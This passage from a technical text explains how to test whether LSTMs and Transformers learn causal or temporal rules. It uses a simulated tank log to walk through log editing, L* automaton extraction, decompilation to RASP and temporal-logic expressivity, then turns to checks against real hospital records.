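$$(\neg\,\text{manual check}) \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{automatic check}.$$

This means no manual check occurs until an automatic one has. They also measure an edited log's implausibility as the share of positions where it differs from the most similar real log.

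Such constraints keep an edited log closer to the logs the network was trained on, but they can also rule out the edit that matters. For example, we can't test whether a network has learned that the automatic check must come first if the constraints forbid logs in which the check doesn't come first. The simulated tank avoids this conflict because both orders are possible and equally common.

### Extracting a rule from the network

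Extraction can find rules that nobody thought to test with edits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, introduced an extraction method for recurrent networks. The method is based on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which builds a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query gets the network's answer for one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton always agrees with the network and, if it doesn't, supplies a counterexample.

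Suppose a network answers "full" if the log contains both a valve opening (A) and a pump start (B), and the first A comes before the first B. Leaving out all other events, L\* works like this:

1. The network answers "not full" for the empty log, for A and for B. The first proposal is therefore an automaton with one state that always answers "not full".
2. The log AB is a counterexample. L\* now also checks what happens when B follows each log. Adding B gives "full" after A but not after the empty log, so these two must be different states. AB is a third state, because its answer is already "full".
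3. The new automaton treats an early pump start as if nothing had happened, so it wrongly answers "full" for BAB. After this counterexample, L\* also checks what happens when AB follows each log, which separates B from the empty log.

The result has four states, one for each row of the table:

| Log so far | Answer now | Answer after adding B | Answer after adding AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | not full | not full | full |
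| A | not full | full | full |
| AB | full | full | full |
| B | not full | not full | not full |

For a network that follows the lamp, the automaton would instead have states for "no lamp yet", "green" and "red", and would ignore the order of the valve and the pump.

Nobody can check every possible sequence, so Weiss and colleagues approximated the equivalence query. They built a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's hidden states into regions. When the two automata gave different results for a sequence, the researchers used the network's output to see which was wrong.

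The method exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One LSTM recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction didn't finish within its 400-second limit, and its last complete automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training set. A failed extraction can therefore mean that a network's behaviour is too complicated for a small automaton, but the cause remains unknown.

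L\* also queries the network on logs such as BAAB, which never occur in the tank data. The network's outputs for these logs may be arbitrary, like the LSTM's outputs for Samel and colleagues' artificial timelines. An experimenter should therefore ignore the parts of the automaton that no realistic log can reach.

### Automata, programs and formulas from Transformers

A Transformer has no single hidden state that it updates from event to event. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) therefore simulates the Transformer with a model that has such a state, then extracts an automaton from that model. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that this automaton describes the intermediate model rather than the Transformer. They applied L\* directly to the Transformer, using the activations just before its output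 as the state.

In their tests, the extracted automaton often reproduced the network's mistakes. One task was to recognise sequences of only 1s. Transformers trained only on valid examples got none of the last ten positions right in long test sequences, because they had never learned to reject anything. The automata predicted these wrong answers perfectly, so they accurately described networks that had learned the wrong rule.

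Parity gave the opposite result. In two of three runs, the extraction returned exactly the right automaton, but on the last ten positions of long sequences, the automata agreed with the networks only about half the time on average. The networks were right for only about the first 17 steps, and the search for counterexamples evidently didn't go far enough to find their later errors. Someone who measured only rule recovery would have wrongly concluded that these networks had learned parity.

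An extracted rule can also be written as a program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small Transformers into programs in a language whose operations mirror attention and the other parts of a layer. They then removed every part of each program that had little effect on the output. For a network that finds the most common character in a string, this reduced the program from 16 million lines to three.

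Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs than in training, and for none of the three on which no network could. In a set of formal languages, it succeeded for nine of the 14 on which a network could handle longer inputs, and for none of the three on which no network could. These results support a link between simple internal rules and generalisation to longer inputs. But extraction failed for five languages on which networks did generalise, so a failed extraction doesn't prove that a network hasn't learned a rule.

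Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, narrow down which rules to look for. They proved that an idealised Transformer with limited numerical precision can express exactly the formulas of a temporal logic with one operator for time, ◇, which means "at some earlier point". The rule for the tank is one of them:

$$\Diamond(\text{pump} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{valve}).$$

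In words, the pump started at some point, and the valve opened at some point before that. The automata for such formulas never return to a state they have left. The four-state automaton above has this property, but the automaton for a pump with a single on-off button doesn't. Over limited lengths, real networks can follow somewhat more complex rules than these formulas can express. Huang and colleagues extracted counting programs from Transformers that checked nested brackets in strings of up to 150 symbols, although the theorem excludes this task when length is unlimited. So a search restricted to these formulas could miss a rule that a network uses.

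Like tests of the hidden state, extracting a state machine needs a comparison with an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained small Transformers on symbols from a process with four hidden states, sorted their activations into four groups, and estimated the probabilities of moving between states. When the symbols clearly indicated the state, the estimates had an error of 0.114, compared with 0.379 after shuffling the states. But an untrained network's error was almost as low, at 0.120, so an accurate state machine was not evidence of learning in that case. When the symbols indicated the state less clearly, training reduced the error from 0.271 to 0.221.

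### Comparing the rule with the network

A rule's agreement with a network on ordinary data is weak evidence that the network uses that rule, because competing rules usually give the same answers there. In the clean version of the tank data, "full if the valve came first" and "full if the lamp is green" give the same answer in 95% of runs, so either rule would pass a 90% agreement criterion for either network. The two rules agree in 50% of runs when the lamp is set at random and in 5% when its association is reversed.

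The extracted rule should therefore predict the network's answers on edited sequences, including its wrong answers. When the lamp's association is reversed, a network that follows the lamp is wrong in 86% of runs. The rule "full if the lamp is green" predicts all of those errors, while the true rule about the valve and the pump predicts only 5% of the network's answers. An experimenter should report the match between the extracted rule and the network's answers separately from rule recovery, which compares the extracted rule with the rule that generated the data.

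The wording of the rule shouldn't affect the score. "The valve came before the pump" and "the pump did not come before the valve" are equivalent when each event occurs once. Hahn, Kreber and colleagues faced a similar scoring problem in *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (2020), where they trained Transformers to produce event sequences that satisfy a given formula. The networks answered 96.8% of test formulas correctly, but their answers often differed from those of the program that generated the training data, so counting only exact matches would have greatly underestimated what the networks had learned.

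A causal graph isn't detailed enough for this comparison. A readout such as Math's seq2cause could correctly show that the valve and the pump affect the tank and that the lamp doesn't. But it wouldn't show whether the valve or the pump has to come first, so it couldn't predict the effect of swapping their order.

### How to interpret the results

If nearly all the LSTMs and Transformers trained on clean data followed the order after every edit, that would support the view that such models learn which events cause which when the rules are simple and the causes are recorded. It wouldn't show that the models store the order as a separate quantity, because showing that requires interchange interventions on the hidden state. It also wouldn't show that they could find the causes when the records omit some of them.

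If many of the networks followed the lamp while the rule learner found the order, that would support the sceptics, as long as the result persisted with more data. If it disappeared with more data, the networks may have had too few runs in which the lamp and the order disagree. The rule learner might also follow the lamp, since a rule about one colour is shorter than a rule about two events. That would be evidence that reliance on cues isn't unique to networks.

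Relying on the lamp when the log is faulty wouldn't count against a network, because the best predictor also relies on it. With a perfect cue, networks trained from different seeds would probably learn different rules, as they did in Liao and Liang's work.

A network could also respond correctly to every edit even though the extraction returned nothing useful. The problem would then be in the extraction method. If Samel and colleagues' LSTM showed this pattern, its failed rule recovery would not be a sign that it relied on spurious signals.

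### Real records

Nobody has a list of the true rules for hospital patients. Editing a patient's record still shows which parts of it a network uses, but evidence about what affects patients has to come from other sources.

One source of rules is what doctors already know about drugs. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) trained a Transformer on intensive care records and used it to continue patients' histories with and without an added drug. It compared the predicted effects with known pharmacology in ten cases, using 500 patients for each. Four effects had the direction expected from how the drug works, two matched patterns that come from how doctors use the drugs, and four were wrong. Nine of the ten differences were statistically significant, including at least three of the wrong ones, so significance did not show whether an effect was real.

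Adding insulin, for example, raised the predicted glucose level, although insulin lowers it. Doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is high, so insulin and high glucose often appear together in the records. Sainsbury and colleagues also shuffled the patients' earlier histories. This roughly halved the predicted effects of steroids on glucose and of diuretics on potassium, which were in the right direction, but left the effect of insulin almost unchanged. They suggest that the correct effects depend more on the individual patient's history than the incorrect one does. Three comparisons are too few to show that shuffling reliably detects confounding, but the method is worth testing further.

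A change in practice can act like a deliberate intervention. Suppose a hospital moves its routine blood tests from 6 am to 4 am. Many healthy patients now have tests at an hour that used to indicate severe illness. A network that relies on the hour will predict too many deaths, while one that relies on the test results should be affected much less. A second hospital that kept its old schedule would help rule out other changes in the same months, such as a flu outbreak. This tests whether the network relies on the hour, but not whether the rest of what it learned is causal.

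A natural experiment can provide a similar test for a suspected cause. If a shortage forces doctors to stop using a drug regardless of how ill their patients are, the change in outcomes is much better evidence of the drug's effect than ordinary records are. The experimenter can remove the drug from earlier patients' records and check whether the network predicts a similar change. The comparison fails if doctors save the remaining supply for the sickest patients, because treatment then depends on severity again.

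Randomised trials avoid this problem. The researcher takes the records of patients like those in the trial, adds the drug to the records, and compares the average change in the network's prediction with the effect the trial measured. A trial can also randomise the order of two treatments, the closest medical equivalent to swapping the valve and the pump. Machines are easier to test because an engineer can toss a coin to set the real lamp before each of 30 runs, then count how often the tank does what the network predicted.
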